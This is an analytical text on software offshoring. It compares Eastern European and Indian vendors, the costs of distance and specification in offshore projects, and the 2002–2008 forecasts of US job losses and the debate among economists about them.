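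If everyone works nine to five, London and Moscow share five working hours a day. London and Bangalore share two and a half in winter and three and a half in summer. New York and Bangalore share none, so a question between them waited overnight. Germany and Poland share all eight, so a question can be answered the same day.

But nearness doesn't explain the whole trade, because many clients were American. In 2011 North American clients provided 49 per cent of EPAM's revenue and European ones 32 per cent. Minsk is closer to New York's time than Bangalore is, but it is still seven or eight hours ahead, which leaves almost no shared working day. Nearby clients didn't all choose Eastern Europe either. In a survey of 93 large German industrial firms that Balatchandirane and colleagues cite, 46 per cent of those that had offshored sent work to India and China and 29 per cent to Eastern Europe.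 A Polish systems engineer with three years' experience earned €15,000 to €18,000 around 2005, against €57,000 to €63,000 for a German one, but India and China were cheaper than Poland by about half.

Being a short flight from the client did not guarantee good communication either. StarSoft, a St Petersburg firm, fell behind on a system for Danish hospitals because it had little contact with the client's side. The American contractor in charge, Computer Sciences Corporation, got the work moving again by bringing some of the Russians to Copenhagen and defining the requirements more strictly.

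### Whether the work was more advanced

Vendors also claimed that Eastern Europeans did harder work than Indians. Luxoft's chief executive, Dmitry Loschinin, who had an obvious interest in the comparison, told the Daily Herald that Indian programmers had traditionally done back-office work, system administration and support, whereas his could develop complex systems, such as software for trading derivatives and a navigation program that matched images from a moving car to a map. The region's programmers did do well in contests, taking 16 of the 24 places in the 2013 final of Google's Code Jam. But those results reflect the skill of a few dozen top programmers, when clients were hiring thousands.

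Company accounts are a better test. The table compares EPAM's revenue by type of work with figures for the same period from Infosys' *Fact Sheet* and other Infosys tables.

| Share of revenue | EPAM, 2011 | Infosys, year to March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 65.5% | 16.8% |
| Product engineering | not listed separately | 3.4% |
| Testing | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Maintenance and support | 8.8% | 21.6% |
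| Infrastructure | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 2.9% | 44.3% |

For every dollar earned from development, Infosys earned $1.29 from maintenance and EPAM earned 13 cents. That supports the vendors' claim, but the two firms' categories don't match well. EPAM's development services included supporting and maintaining clients' products, while the last line for Infosys includes consulting and systems integration, some of which involves building software. The two ratios would be equal if a third of EPAM's development revenue were really maintenance and a third of Infosys's remaining revenue were really development. That would be a lot of mislabelling, so the claim probably holds for these two firms, though less strongly than the table suggests.

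Clients don't seem to have paid Eastern European firms much more for difficult work. EPAM's revenue was about $41,000 per employee in 2011 and Infosys's about $47,000 in its financial year, using staff numbers at the end of each. The comparison favors Infosys a little, because EPAM was hiring faster and Infosys billed more than a quarter of its working time outside India, often at clients' premises, where rates were higher. Still, a large premium for difficult work should have been visible. An fDi Intelligence article puts IT exports per worker at $58,000 in Belarus and $41,000 in India, but its own totals for Belarus's Hi-Tech Park come to only $29,000 per engineer.

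EPAM's clients were also becoming more like those of the Indian firms. The share of its revenue from software and technology companies, which buy product development, fell from 38.5 per cent in 2009 to 26.2 per cent in 2011, while the share from banks and other financial companies doubled from 11.4 to 22.8 per cent.

Eastern European firms did new or complex development under some contracts and routine work under others. StarSoft and SirsiDynix, an American company, each supplied 25 developers and built a new library management system together in a year. BT, the British telecoms company, used EPAM for complex product development and had its Indian suppliers test the code. Yet Deutsche Bank hired Luxoft partly for maintenance, and Siemens Business Services, a large German vendor, used Russia for labour-intensive, repetitive programming while its Indian office developed applications for SAP's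 software. BT's manager thought the stereotypes of bold Russians and obedient Indians were true only up to a point, having met EPAM staff who did just what they were told. Marovitz said he would send maintenance of programs in old languages such as COBOL to India because Russian developers disliked doing it.

### Ukraine as twelve managers saw it

*The Embeddedness of Software Development in the Ukraine*, by Hardy and Hollinshead, is the most detailed academic account of the trade and examines how firmly the work had become established there. Hardy and Hollinshead interviewed twelve chief executives and senior managers of European and American companies that had software written in Ukraine, for between 45 minutes and two hours each, and gave the companies invented names. The study covers only the clients' side, and only managers for whom Ukraine had worked well enough to stay, at least for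 the time being.

The Soviet bloc's oldest and largest centre for cybernetics, the study of control systems, had been in Ukraine, and Ukrainian universities still produced strong mathematicians. One marketing director said Ukrainians had a lot of expertise in calculating missile paths. The managers said they had come for both skill and price. Some had scored countries on cost, technical skills, English and business conditions, and cost decided their choice. Others had friends or business contacts in Ukraine and never considered anywhere else.

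The price advantage shrank quickly. The managers agreed that a developer in Ukraine cost about $450 a month in 2004 and $1,500 in 2008, an increase of 35 per cent a year. Clients could leave easily because they owned no factory there and lost only the six months or so it took a new programmer to learn their code. Most developers were self-employed or on flexible contracts. They officially earned the minimum wage in Ukrainian currency and received the rest in dollars offshore, so a departing client owed severance pay only on the small official part. Companies that had chosen Ukraine by scoring countries on cost were already looking at South America and Nigeria.

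How a company managed its programmers affected how likely it was to stay. Two of the firms worked in cycles of a few weeks, kept in daily contact by video and invested in training, and they were less inclined to move. At the other extreme, the chief executive of an American internet company had not met any of his Ukrainian team in eight years. He could have managed a team in any country the same way, because he tracked the work through software that listed tasks and expected times, and he dismissed programmers who were consistently slow.

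Hardy and Hollinshead placed the Ukrainian work at the bottom of the value chain, the sequence of activities that turns an idea into a product someone buys. The foreign companies kept sales, finance and the rights to the software. This complicates the vendors' claim about advanced work, since a programmer can solve a difficult problem and still have no say over the product. Similarly, EPAM's largest client, Thomson Reuters, owned what EPAM wrote for it and could end their agreement without cause at six months' notice.

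### The war

EPAM warned in its 2011 report that some competitors operated from more stable countries. About 5,700 of its 8,125 employees were then in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, partly through Belarus, putting EPAM's operations in all three countries at risk at once.

Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, measured how many programmers left Russia. He took a list of very active contributors to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the locations on their profiles in February 2021 and November 2022. By the second date, 11.1 per cent of the 15,543 Russian developers listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers in ten nearby countries not directly involved in the war. Another 13.2 per cent of the Russians had removed or obscured their location, so the true number who left was probably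 higher. Those who left had been more active and had worked with more people than those who stayed.

The figure for Belarus was 16.8 per cent, but people had also been leaving since the disputed presidential election and protests of 2020. Only 4.2 per cent of Ukrainian developers listed a new country, a count that leaves out moves within Ukraine. Wachs estimates that, with the Russians' arrival, the number of developers rose by 42 per cent in Armenia, 60 per cent in Cyprus and 94 per cent in Georgia. All three are within an hour of Moscow time, so a programmer who moved there could keep working the same hours for the same client.

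## Which software work moved and which stayed

A programmer who left Moscow for Tbilisi in 2022 could keep the same foreign client because code is easy to send over a network, but much of what the software industry sells is harder to deliver that way. In 2003, after almost thirty years of exports, India had a sizeable share of the world market for writing applications and very little of the market for anything else. The table uses figures that Dossani and Kenney took from Nasscom and their own interviews.

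| Type of work | World spending, 2003 | American rate per hour | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing applications | $18.4 billion | $25 | 16.4% |
| Managed services | $124.9 billion | $60–120 | 1.6% |
| Consulting and design | $41.5 billion | $80–120 | under 1% |
| System integration, software | $62.4 billion | $40 | under 1% |
| System integration, installation and support | $91.7 billion | $18–25 | under 1% |
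| Training | $18.5 billion | $40 | none |

Managed services means running a client's programs, networks or computers on its behalf. System integration means making separate products work together.

Whether work could be done remotely seems to have mattered more than how little it paid. Installing and supporting systems was the worst-paid work in the table, yet India had less than 1 per cent of it, probably because much of it still needed somebody in the client's building. Managed services paid more than twice as much as programming, and some of that work had already gone to India because engineers could look after computers over the internet.

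Writing applications was a small market, about 5 per cent of the total. India's 16.4 per cent share of it was worth some $3 billion, and its 1.6 per cent share of managed services about $2 billion. These are shares of spending, and Indian vendors charged less per hour, so India's share of the hours worked was larger. If they charged half as much as their rivals, 16.4 per cent of the spending bought about 28 per cent of the hours.

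Dossani and Kenney also estimate that India's share of the programmers behind American software rose from 3 per cent in 1995 to over 30 per cent in 2005. They seem to have calculated these shares from employment and export figures rather than counted the programmers. In 2005 Indian exporters employed 513,000 people, two-thirds of their exports went to the United States, and 60 per cent of exports were programming. Multiplying these figures gives about 205,000 Indian programmers alongside 450,000 American ones, or 31 per cent. The same calculation for 1995 gives 2.8 per cent.

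The method assumes that an exporter's staff, including its managers and recruiters, were divided among tasks in the same proportions as its revenue. It also depends on a suspiciously sudden rise in reported employment that year. With the 2004 figure of 345,000, India's share would be about 23 per cent, still eight times its share ten years earlier.

### Specify, hand over, check

Programming moved first because a client could describe it in advance, hand it over and check what came back. With a good specification, someone in Bangalore can write code that checks a bank balance without knowing why the bank wants it. Handing over the work is practical if the programmer needs nothing else from the client's site, and standard machines and languages had made that much easier by the 1990s. Checking the work is practical if the client can confirm that the code is correct for less than it would cost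 to write it at home.

Work stayed where one of these steps failed. An analyst who has to find out what the payments staff want cannot specify that work in advance, because the analyst's job is to produce the specification. A consultant's advice on which systems a bank should buy is easy to email but hard to check, since the bank may not learn for years whether it was good.

Aspray and colleagues list nine reasons why a company might not send work abroad. The work may not be routine, or it may be impossible to do at a distance. The infrastructure at the destination may be too weak, or the vendor's staff may know computing but not the company's business. The company may fear for its privacy, data security or intellectual property, or may not want to lose control of something important, lose its own expertise or hurt its employees' morale. The operation abroad may cost too much, or cultural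 differences may get in the way. The company may also be able to reach the same goal by outsourcing at home or merging its own departments.

Most of these reasons can disappear without any change in the task, as when a country lays cables or a vendor's programmers learn banking. Work that could easily move may also stay. For example, a bank may keep a perfectly specified program at home because it handles customers' account numbers. Aspray and colleagues conclude that even where companies can offshore a type of work, they won't offshore every job of that type. Lists of vulnerable occupations therefore give an upper limit on what will move.

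### A bank report rewritten in Bangalore

Suppose a New York bank hires an Indian vendor to rewrite a 1980s program for newer computers. The program prints a monthly list of overdue loans for each branch. Assume the programming takes 400 hours, programmers and analysts in New York cost $60 an hour, and the vendor charges $20 an hour.

The bank's analyst starts by specifying a report of every loan more than 30 days late, sorted by branch, with totals. Explaining it to a New York colleague who had worked on the loan system for years would take the analyst about 20 hours. Writing the specification for Bangalore takes 80 hours, because the analyst must also explain file layouts and abbreviations that everyone in the New York office knows.

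The programmer then finds 212 loans at branch 999, which isn't on the bank's list of branches. The analyst asks around and finds a clerk in the loans department who explains that 999 holds loans from branches that have closed. Every month the clerk reassigns them by hand to the nearest open branch. Nobody had written this down. Because of the time difference, each question like this also delays the work by a day.

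The first version counts the 30 days from the date on the bill, but the bank counts from the date the payment was due. The programmer followed the specification, which said only "30 days late". The vendor spends 100 hours on this and other corrections, and the analyst spends 20 explaining them.

In acceptance testing, the analyst runs the old and new programs on the same three months of loans and compares the results line by line. Most pages match, but the totals differ on a few because the old program has been leaving out one kind of loan for years. Somebody at the bank must decide whether the new report should repeat the mistake.

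| Step | Hours if done in New York | Hours if done in India |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 20 analyst | 80 analyst |
| Questions | 10 analyst | 30 analyst |
| Programming | 400 programmer | 400 programmer |
| Rework | 20 programmer | 100 programmer, 20 analyst |
| Acceptance | 30 analyst | 50 analyst |
| Total cost | $28,800 | $20,800 |

The vendor's rate is two-thirds lower, but the bank saves only 28 per cent. It saves $40 on each programming hour it moves to the vendor and pays $60 for each extra hour of the analyst's time. Another 133 hours of the analyst's time, a little over three weeks, would eliminate the saving.

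The rewrite is an easy case because the bank can compare the new program with the old one. If the bank wanted a report that predicted which loans would go bad, nobody could check the first version line by line, and managers would probably change the specification after seeing that version.

### Six projects at a German bank

The hours in the example are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened at a large German financial company. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) covers six projects that the company gave to Indian vendors. The researchers conducted 27 interviews, mostly with the company's managers and team members and the vendors' staff. The company had not recorded the hours its own people spent helping the vendors, so the researchers rated each project's extra cost from the interviews.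 They deliberately chose some projects that top managers considered expensive and some that the managers did not, so the study cannot show how common the problem was.

The extra costs were highest for rewriting a current-account system more than 25 years old. The system contained business rules that the bank's own business staff no longer knew about. The vendor was meant to do 60 per cent of the work, but a manager on the business side said it did 30. In a project to build a billing system for corporate customers, the bank eventually took back everything except the programming.

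The extra costs were lowest for maintaining two payment applications. Most of that work was standard upgrades to the operating system, database and programming language, and the bank could document most of what the applications did. A web portal showing information about investment products, which required little knowledge of the bank, also cost relatively little extra.

Dibbern and colleagues expected some of the cost to come from guarding against vendors that cut corners, but found little evidence of this. The vendors' staff worked hard but did not understand the bank. Many came straight from university, and people left so often that the bank's employees had to explain the same things again. Five of the six projects produced lower quality than the bank had expected. On the web portal, the programmers asked so few questions that the bank sketched the screens in a storyboard to make sure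 they had understood. In the invented example, the programmer's question about branch 999 is a good sign, because a programmer who didn't ask would have printed the wrong report.

A client could make up for the vendor's lack of knowledge by teaching the vendor its business, or by writing instructions so detailed that the vendor did not need to understand the business. Either way, the client's own expensive staff did this work. Dibbern and colleagues cite earlier estimates that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before.

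### What distance did to the speed of work

The best measurements of how distance affects software work come from inside one company. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) examined two departments of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. One had about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India, and the other had about 90 in the American Midwest and Ireland. Both departments logged every software change as a numbered "modification request" to add a feature or fix a fault, recording who asked for the change, who edited the code and when.

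Herbsleb and Mockus measured the time from the first edit to the last for all 7,201 change requests from July 1997 to July 1999. In the department spread over Europe and India, a change took an average of about 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were at two or more. In the other department, the averages were 7 and 18 days. In both departments, changes that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long.

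A survey in the first department supported this. Employees reported about two delays a month waiting for information or a decision from someone at their own site, and about two waiting for someone at another site. The local delays averaged 0.9 days and the distant ones 2.4 days.

Herbsleb and Mockus found that changes made across sites took longer because they involved more people than comparable changes at a single site. Once they accounted for the size of the change, the number of parts of the system it touched and the number of people who worked on it, being at several sites had no direct effect on how long the change took. They also tested whether cross-site changes were slower because they were bigger, and found no support for this.

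They suggest several reasons, which they call speculative. An engineer who doesn't know the right expert in another country may recruit two or three people who each know part of the answer. A local expert can give advice in five minutes, but a distant one may have to schedule the work and make the change themselves. The survey did find that people had less contact with other sites. In an average week they dealt with 16 colleagues at their own site and 5 at other sites. Respondents also said they helped distant colleagues with heavy workloads as much as local ones, but that distant colleagues helped them less.

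These numbers measure days, not money, and engineers can do other work while they wait for an answer. Most changes also stayed within one site. In the first department about 16 per cent crossed sites, so the average change took roughly 6.2 days, about a quarter longer than if every change had taken 5. The departments did not manage to reduce this dependence between sites, and in the first one the share of changes that crossed sites rose from about 12 to 23 per cent.

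Most of the engineers were also Lucent employees. Herbsleb and Mockus warn that outsourcing might give different results, although one of the Indian sites belonged to a contractor whose staff took part in projects much as Lucent's did.

Splitting the work into separate parts did not remove the problem. In an earlier case study of a project spread over several sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest stage was integration, when engineers combined the separately written parts. The sites had plans and interface specifications, but these did not cover every problem, and engineers at different sites did not have the casual conversations that would have caught the rest.

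Later work on quality is more encouraging. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared post-release failures in parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista that teams at one location built with failures in parts built across locations. The difference was negligible, and it shrank further when the study accounted for the number of developers. That fits the Lucent result, in which distance did harm by adding people. The German bank's software was probably disappointing more because the vendors didn't understand its business than because of distance itself.

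Some of the problems of distance also arise within a single workplace. Herbsleb and Mockus cite research from the 1970s which found that engineers with offices 30 metres apart communicated almost as rarely as those many miles apart. A company whose programmers already worked in another building had lost much of the benefit of being close before it sent any work to India.

### How the line moved

According to Aspray and colleagues, people at first believed that only low-level work, such as routine maintenance and testing, would go abroad. But vendors had a strong incentive to take on higher-level work, because it paid more. Programming fell from 90 per cent of India's software exports in 1995 to 60 per cent about a decade later. Engineering services, research and product development together rose from 8 per cent of exports in 1999 to 23 per cent in 2005.

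India kept expanding its programming work as it added new kinds of software work. Its exports of custom programming and maintenance grew from $3.65 billion in the financial year 2001 to an estimated $10.2 billion in 2006, while all its other software exports grew faster, from $1.65 billion to $6.9 billion.

Some of the new work took less skill than programming. Installing a program or fixing a fault once required a visit, but the internet let technicians do much of this work from India. Other work was more advanced. By 2006 Wipro employed 14,000 people in contract research and development, which Dossani and Kenney say made it the largest firm of its kind in software. In 2005 it filed 68 American patents for its clients. Foreign companies' share of Indian export revenue also rose, from 14.5 per cent in 2001 to 31 per cent in 2005. Dossani and Kenney believe these companies brought much of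 the advanced work with them, but lacked the data to prove it.

Their interviews with companies show how the change happened. Agilent, an American maker of measuring equipment, started in India in 2001 with parts lists and data entry. In 2002 it assigned ten people there to automate software tests, but the attempt failed at first because the Indian and American teams did not coordinate. Agilent set aside more time for coordination, and by 2005 teams in both countries were jointly developing its electronics design software.

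SAP twice expanded the work it gave its Bangalore office. In 2000 it began by using programmers there when projects in Germany needed them, and soon over 30 per cent of its Bangalore staff were leaving each year. In 2003 it gave Bangalore all the programming for selected projects. People stayed longer, but managing whole projects from Germany took a lot of coordination, so in 2004 SAP moved some of the project managers to Bangalore too. By 2006 it had 3,200 people there, and the share leaving each year had fallen to 12 per cent.

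SAP solved the problem by moving the people who had been answering the questions, not by writing better specifications. The same thing happened at Ketera, a Californian company that sold inventory software. After most of its staff moved to India, its managers missed talking in corridors and at whiteboards, until one of them realised that those conversations were still happening, but in India. Work that depends on unwritten knowledge can move if the people who have that knowledge, or can acquire it, are in the other country too.

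Some work stayed in the United States. Ketera's American office still decided what the market wanted, and the Indian team turned that into specifications. Broadcom, a chip company, filed 140 American patent applications from Bangalore between 2003 and 2005, but its team there found it hard to understand customers from a distance. When Bangalore led a project, it sent one engineer to the United States for eight weeks after the first release. Tensilica, a small Californian chip designer, gave up on having a vendor test its products because it took too much of its American managers' time.

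Testing was supposed to be easy to send abroad, so Tensilica's experience suggests that a task's name is a poor guide to how easily it can be offshored. Dossani and Kenney found surprisingly high coordination costs in every case they studied, and they blamed the complexity of the work, not poor communications. Their cases are few, and most of the companies had stuck with India, so the costs may have been higher at companies outside the sample. By 2006 they had also found no successful product that originated in India, only work there on products conceived in rich countries.

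### Routine work that stayed and varied work that moved

Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, found no evidence that routine work in the American workforce was easier to move offshore than complex work, contrary to many accounts of offshoring. They surveyed 2,513 people in the summer of 2008, asking how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks and whether someone could do their work from a remote location. Among people who did repetitive tasks for more than half the day, 18.3 per cent said their jobs could be done remotely, compared with 32.2 per cent of everyone else. When trained coders rated the same jobs from descriptions of the work, they found essentially no difference between the two groups.

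Blinder and Krueger trust the coders' ratings most, with good reason. Only 14 per cent of production workers, most of whom work in factories, rated their own jobs as offshorable, while the coders rated 81 per cent of them that way. These workers have to be in the factory, but the factory itself can be moved to China. Mistakes like this in the workers' own ratings made repetitive work look less offshorable than it was. The safer finding is that repetitive work was neither more nor less offshorable than other work.

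How repetitive a job is does not determine whether it can move abroad. Data entry and clearing restaurant tables are both repetitive, but only data entry can be done from Manila. Programming and surgery are both varied, but only programming can be done from another country. Repetition is not among the criteria that Jensen and Kletzer report in *Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*. They write that researchers generally regard a service job as movable if it involves little face-to-face contact with customers, deals mostly in information and can be done over the internet.

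Nearly all software work already meets the last two of those conditions, so other differences decide what moves. In software, "routine" usually means standardised and well documented, so upgrading a database is routine even if no two upgrades are alike. Dossani and Kenney count most custom programming as routine, but Blinder and Krueger's respondents would not have seen it as short, repetitive tasks. The two findings are compatible because "routine" means something different in each.

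Blinder and Krueger also separate offshorability, which is whether someone could do a job from abroad, from offshoring, which is whether a company has moved it. Radiologists can read X-rays from anywhere, but American licensing rules largely keep the work in the country. Programmers need no licence, and the instructions for the coders who rated the jobs gave computer programming as an example of the highest offshorability score. But the coders rated whole jobs, so a programmer who works from a finished specification gets the same score as one who spends the morning asking the loans department about branch 999.

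## The forecasts of job loss, 2002 to 2008

Most forecasts of American job losses from offshoring rated whole occupations, as Blinder and Krueger's coders did. Forecasters usually took the government's list of occupations, judged how easily each one could move abroad, and added up the workers in those that could. Some then estimated how many of those jobs would leave by a certain year. Others gave only the number that could leave, which is much larger and easy to misquote.

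### Forrester's 3.3 million

In November 2002 John McCarthy, an analyst at Forrester, predicted that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015, about 600,000 of them by 2005. According to a 2004 GAO review of such studies, he sorted service work into 18 groups of occupations and ranked each on four factors related to offshoring. He used his judgement to set the share of jobs that would move abroad at each rank by 2005, 2010 and 2015, then applied these shares to each group's employment in 2000 and added up the results.

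In May 2004 Forrester raised its total forecast to 3.4 million jobs, because the government had updated its employment figures. It raised its forecast for the end of 2005 much more, from 588,000 to 830,000. By its count, 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003. Forrester drew on surveys of companies, four trips to India and briefings from vendors, who had an interest in predicting growth.

These numbers imply that offshoring would grow by 62 per cent a year for two years and then by 15 per cent a year for ten. The forecast depends heavily on the slower rate, which nobody could have known in 2004. At 10 per cent a year, the 2015 total would have been 2.2 million, and at 20 per cent, it would have been 5.1 million.

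Computing accounted for about a sixth of the jobs Forrester expected to move abroad. Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating* reports that Forrester expected IT jobs abroad to rise from 102,000 in 2003 to 542,000 in 2015, and office jobs to reach 1.6 million. The United States had only about 2.8 million computer and mathematical jobs in 2002, so 542,000 was nearly a fifth of them. Forrester's total was about 6.5 per cent of the jobs in all the occupations it covered. If its IT category roughly matched the government's, Forrester expected computing to lose jobs at three times the average rate.

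### Other counts

GAO's review also covered work by Bardhan and Kroll of the University of California, Berkeley, by the consultancies Deloitte, Gartner and Global Insight, and by the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bardhan and Kroll, 2003 | Added up all jobs in occupations with features linked to offshoring | 14 million jobs at risk, 11% of the workforce |
| Deloitte, 2003 | Surveyed large financial firms about their plans | 850,000 financial jobs may move, 15% of the industry |
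| Gartner, 2003 | Talked to buyers and sellers of IT services | 500,000 IT jobs may go by the end of 2004 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2003 | Asked industry experts what share of jobs could move | Up to 6 million jobs affected over a decade |
| Global Insight, 2004 | Simulated the economy with and without offshoring | 104,000 IT jobs lost from 2000 to 2003 |

In July 2003, Gartner forecast that half a million jobs would move offshore in less than eighteen months. That was nearly three times the number of IT jobs that Forrester expected to have moved by a year after Gartner's deadline. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, since Gartner used an industry association's count of 10.3 million IT practitioners, almost four times the government's count of computer and mathematical jobs. Deloitte estimated the size of the American financial workforce from the size of the German financial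 industry.

GAO complained that many of these studies left out jobs that offshoring might create elsewhere. Some also measured losses against employment in a single year, as if the labour market would not otherwise change, and several relied on conversations with industry representatives instead of proper samples. Global Insight did try to count the offsetting gains, but assumed that offshoring saved 40 per cent of the cost of the work. That looks high compared with the estimates Dibbern and colleagues cite, in which about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more.

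### Blinder's index

In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs could be offshored, based mostly on each job's industry. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), he looked at occupations instead. He and a research assistant read descriptions of 817 occupations in O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor, and scored each from 0 to 100 for how easily it could be offshored.

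The first question was whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. Child care workers do, so they scored at the bottom, and Blinder treated every occupation scoring 25 or less as impossible to move abroad. If the worker could be elsewhere, the next question was whether the worker had to be near the rest of the work unit. Proofreaders do not, and occupations like theirs scored 76 or more. Factory workers do, but the whole factory can move abroad, so most factory jobs scored between 51 and 75. Oil field workers scored between 26 and 50 because their whole unit has to stay where the oil is. Within these bands, occupations that depended more on face-to-face contact scored lower.

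| Occupation | Score | Workers, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | 389,090 |
| Computer systems analysts | 93 | 492,120 |
| Software engineers, applications | 74 | 455,980 |
| Software engineers, systems software | 74 | 320,720 |

Programmers tied with data entry clerks as the easiest workers to replace from abroad. The score for software engineers fits what happened at SAP and Ketera, where work that depended on colleagues could move if the colleagues moved too. The score for systems analysts is harder to accept, because it was hard to find out from India what a client needed.

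Blinder then chose three cut-offs. Occupations that scored 51 or more had 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2 per cent of American employment in 2004. Lowering the cut-off to 37 raised the share to 25.6 per cent, and lowering it to 26 raised it to 29.0 per cent, or 37.8 million jobs. All four software occupations scored above the highest cut-off, so all three counts include them.

By these percentages, Blinder meant that Americans in those jobs could face competition from workers in countries such as India within a decade or two, and he said repeatedly that they were not forecasts of losses. He expected only a fraction of the jobs to leave, just as the United States still had some textile and steel workers after decades of foreign competition. A score of 100 was a rank, not a probability. He did not try to predict which occupations would grow or shrink for other reasons. The Congressional Research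 Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers* adds that some employers had brought jobs back because they were unhappy with the quality.

The scores were also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Blinder hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently, using the same two criteria of location and personal contact. He reported that the two of them agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether an occupation could move at all, but the counts in his table come to 73 per cent. Two people answering at random, each saying yes as often as these two did, would have agreed 52 per cent of the time. Among the occupations that both thought could move, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. The range from 22 to 29 per cent reflects different cutoff scores, but not the chance that someone else would have scored the jobs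 differently.

Blinder also found that workers in the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs earned about 14 per cent less than similarly educated workers in the least offshorable jobs he scored. Few service jobs had moved by then, so he suspected that the threat of competition was already holding down pay, which would mean a programmer could lose income to offshoring without losing a job. The result was only just statistically significant, and other differences between the occupations could explain it.

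### The computing association's upper limit

The Association for Computing Machinery's task force was more cautious. In 2006 Aspray and colleagues noted reports that 12 to 14 million American jobs were vulnerable over the next 15 years, and called this at best an upper limit. They estimated that about 2 to 3 per cent of IT jobs had been lost each year so far, which they considered small compared with the number of jobs the economy destroyed and created each year.

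That rate is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Applied to 2.8 million jobs, it means a loss of about 55,000 to 83,000 a year, while Forrester counted 102,000 IT jobs abroad in total at the end of 2003. Global Insight estimated a loss of 2.8 per cent over three years, or about 1 per cent a year. Even at the higher rate, employers could avoid many layoffs by not replacing people who left, but this would leave fewer openings for people looking for a first job, whom none of these forecasts counted separately.

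### The argument among economists

In February 2004 Gregory Mankiw, who chaired President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, said that outsourcing was "probably a plus for the economy in the long run". In his view, it made no economic difference whether imports came by ship or over fibre-optic cables. Critics accused him of endorsing the export of American jobs. John Kerry, campaigning for president, called companies that moved work abroad "Benedict Arnolds", after the American general who defected to the British. In a poll that May, 69 per cent of Americans thought outsourcing hurt the economy and 17 per cent thought it helped.

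Most trade economists sided with Mankiw. In *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan complained that politicians confused buying services from a distance with importing car parts or building factories abroad. They noted that even Forrester's forecast meant an outflow of at most 300,000 jobs a year, or 0.53 per cent of the 56.7 million jobs in the affected occupations. The American economy destroyed about 30 million jobs a year and created about as many. By their count, the number of Indians serving American clients had risen by 247,000 in four years, or about 62,000 a year, and adding Ireland, the Philippines and other countries brought the total to no more than 90,000 a year.

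The economists argued that offshoring could also create work. Information Management Consultants, a Virginia firm, wanted to write software to help biotech companies use new research on the human genome. The project was too expensive to do entirely in the United States, so the firm's Indian subsidiary did most of the coding. The firm later employed six engineers in America for every one in India. This is an example of the productivity effect in one company, but Bhagwati and colleagues gave no evidence on how common such cases were.

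They also thought that the United States probably sold more services of this kind than it bought. This is weak evidence about jobs, because a growing surplus in services trade doesn't necessarily mean any change in offshoring, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) warned. Mankiw and the economist Phillip Swagel later concluded that offshoring was unlikely to explain much of the weak American job market of 2001 to 2004.

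*Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a reply to the Foreign Affairs article from the Washington think tank ITIF, accused Blinder of overstating the number of jobs likely to move, "probably by a factor of 10". ITIF said he had counted too many jobs as tradable, assumed that too many of those would go, and ignored the new jobs that service exports would create. But Blinder was guessing how many jobs might move, so the charge that he overestimated how many would go misreads him. A tenth of his figure was still 4 to 6 million jobs, more than Forrester predicted.

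Comparing the forecast losses with the whole economy was a better response to the public panic than to programmers' concerns. A loss of 3.4 million jobs spread over 52 million would be hard to notice. The 542,000 IT jobs in the same forecast would have come out of a much smaller group, whose members had spent years learning their trade.

### When a trading partner catches up

A few economists worried about offshoring's effect on American incomes, which job counts could not settle. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, argued that a poor country's progress in goods that America had been better at making could permanently lower American income per head. Samuelson had invented many of the models that trade economists used, so his colleagues could not dismiss him as a protectionist who misunderstood the models.

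The argument depends on how much a country's exports will buy. Suppose America makes software and India makes shirts, and one program buys 100 shirts. If India gets better at making shirts, a program buys more of them and Americans gain. If India learns to make software, fewer people need the American kind, and a program might buy only 60 shirts. American programmers work as hard as before, but the country can afford less. It may still be better off trading than sewing its own shirts, so the argument does not by itself justify tariffs.

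Ralph Gomory, a mathematician and former head of research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol had made a related case in their 2000 book, Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests. They argued that a rich country gains while a very poor partner develops, but can start to lose once the partner takes over enough of its industries.

Bhagwati and colleagues replied by separating two changes that people often discussed together. When a new technology makes a service tradable, the importing country gains much as it does when shipping gets cheaper, unless the prices of its other exports fall enough to cancel the gain. When the number of skilled workers abroad increases, the effect depends on what those workers go on to sell. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, was warning at the time that India and China would soon have 300 million highly skilled workers. Bhagwati and colleagues accepted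 that this was a separate theoretical question but doubted that the danger was real. In 2005 GAO's *Offshoring of Services* attributed the disagreement to the newness of the trade, poor data and different theoretical expectations.

### Students who chose something else

Students reacted to the scare before economists could settle whether it was justified. Vardi, in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*, recalls that parents and students became convinced that IT had no future. American computing enrolments, which had already fallen after the dot-com and telecoms crashes, "took another dive". Vardi had co-chaired the task force that the Association for Computing Machinery set up in 2004, partly because of such doubts about computing as a field of study.

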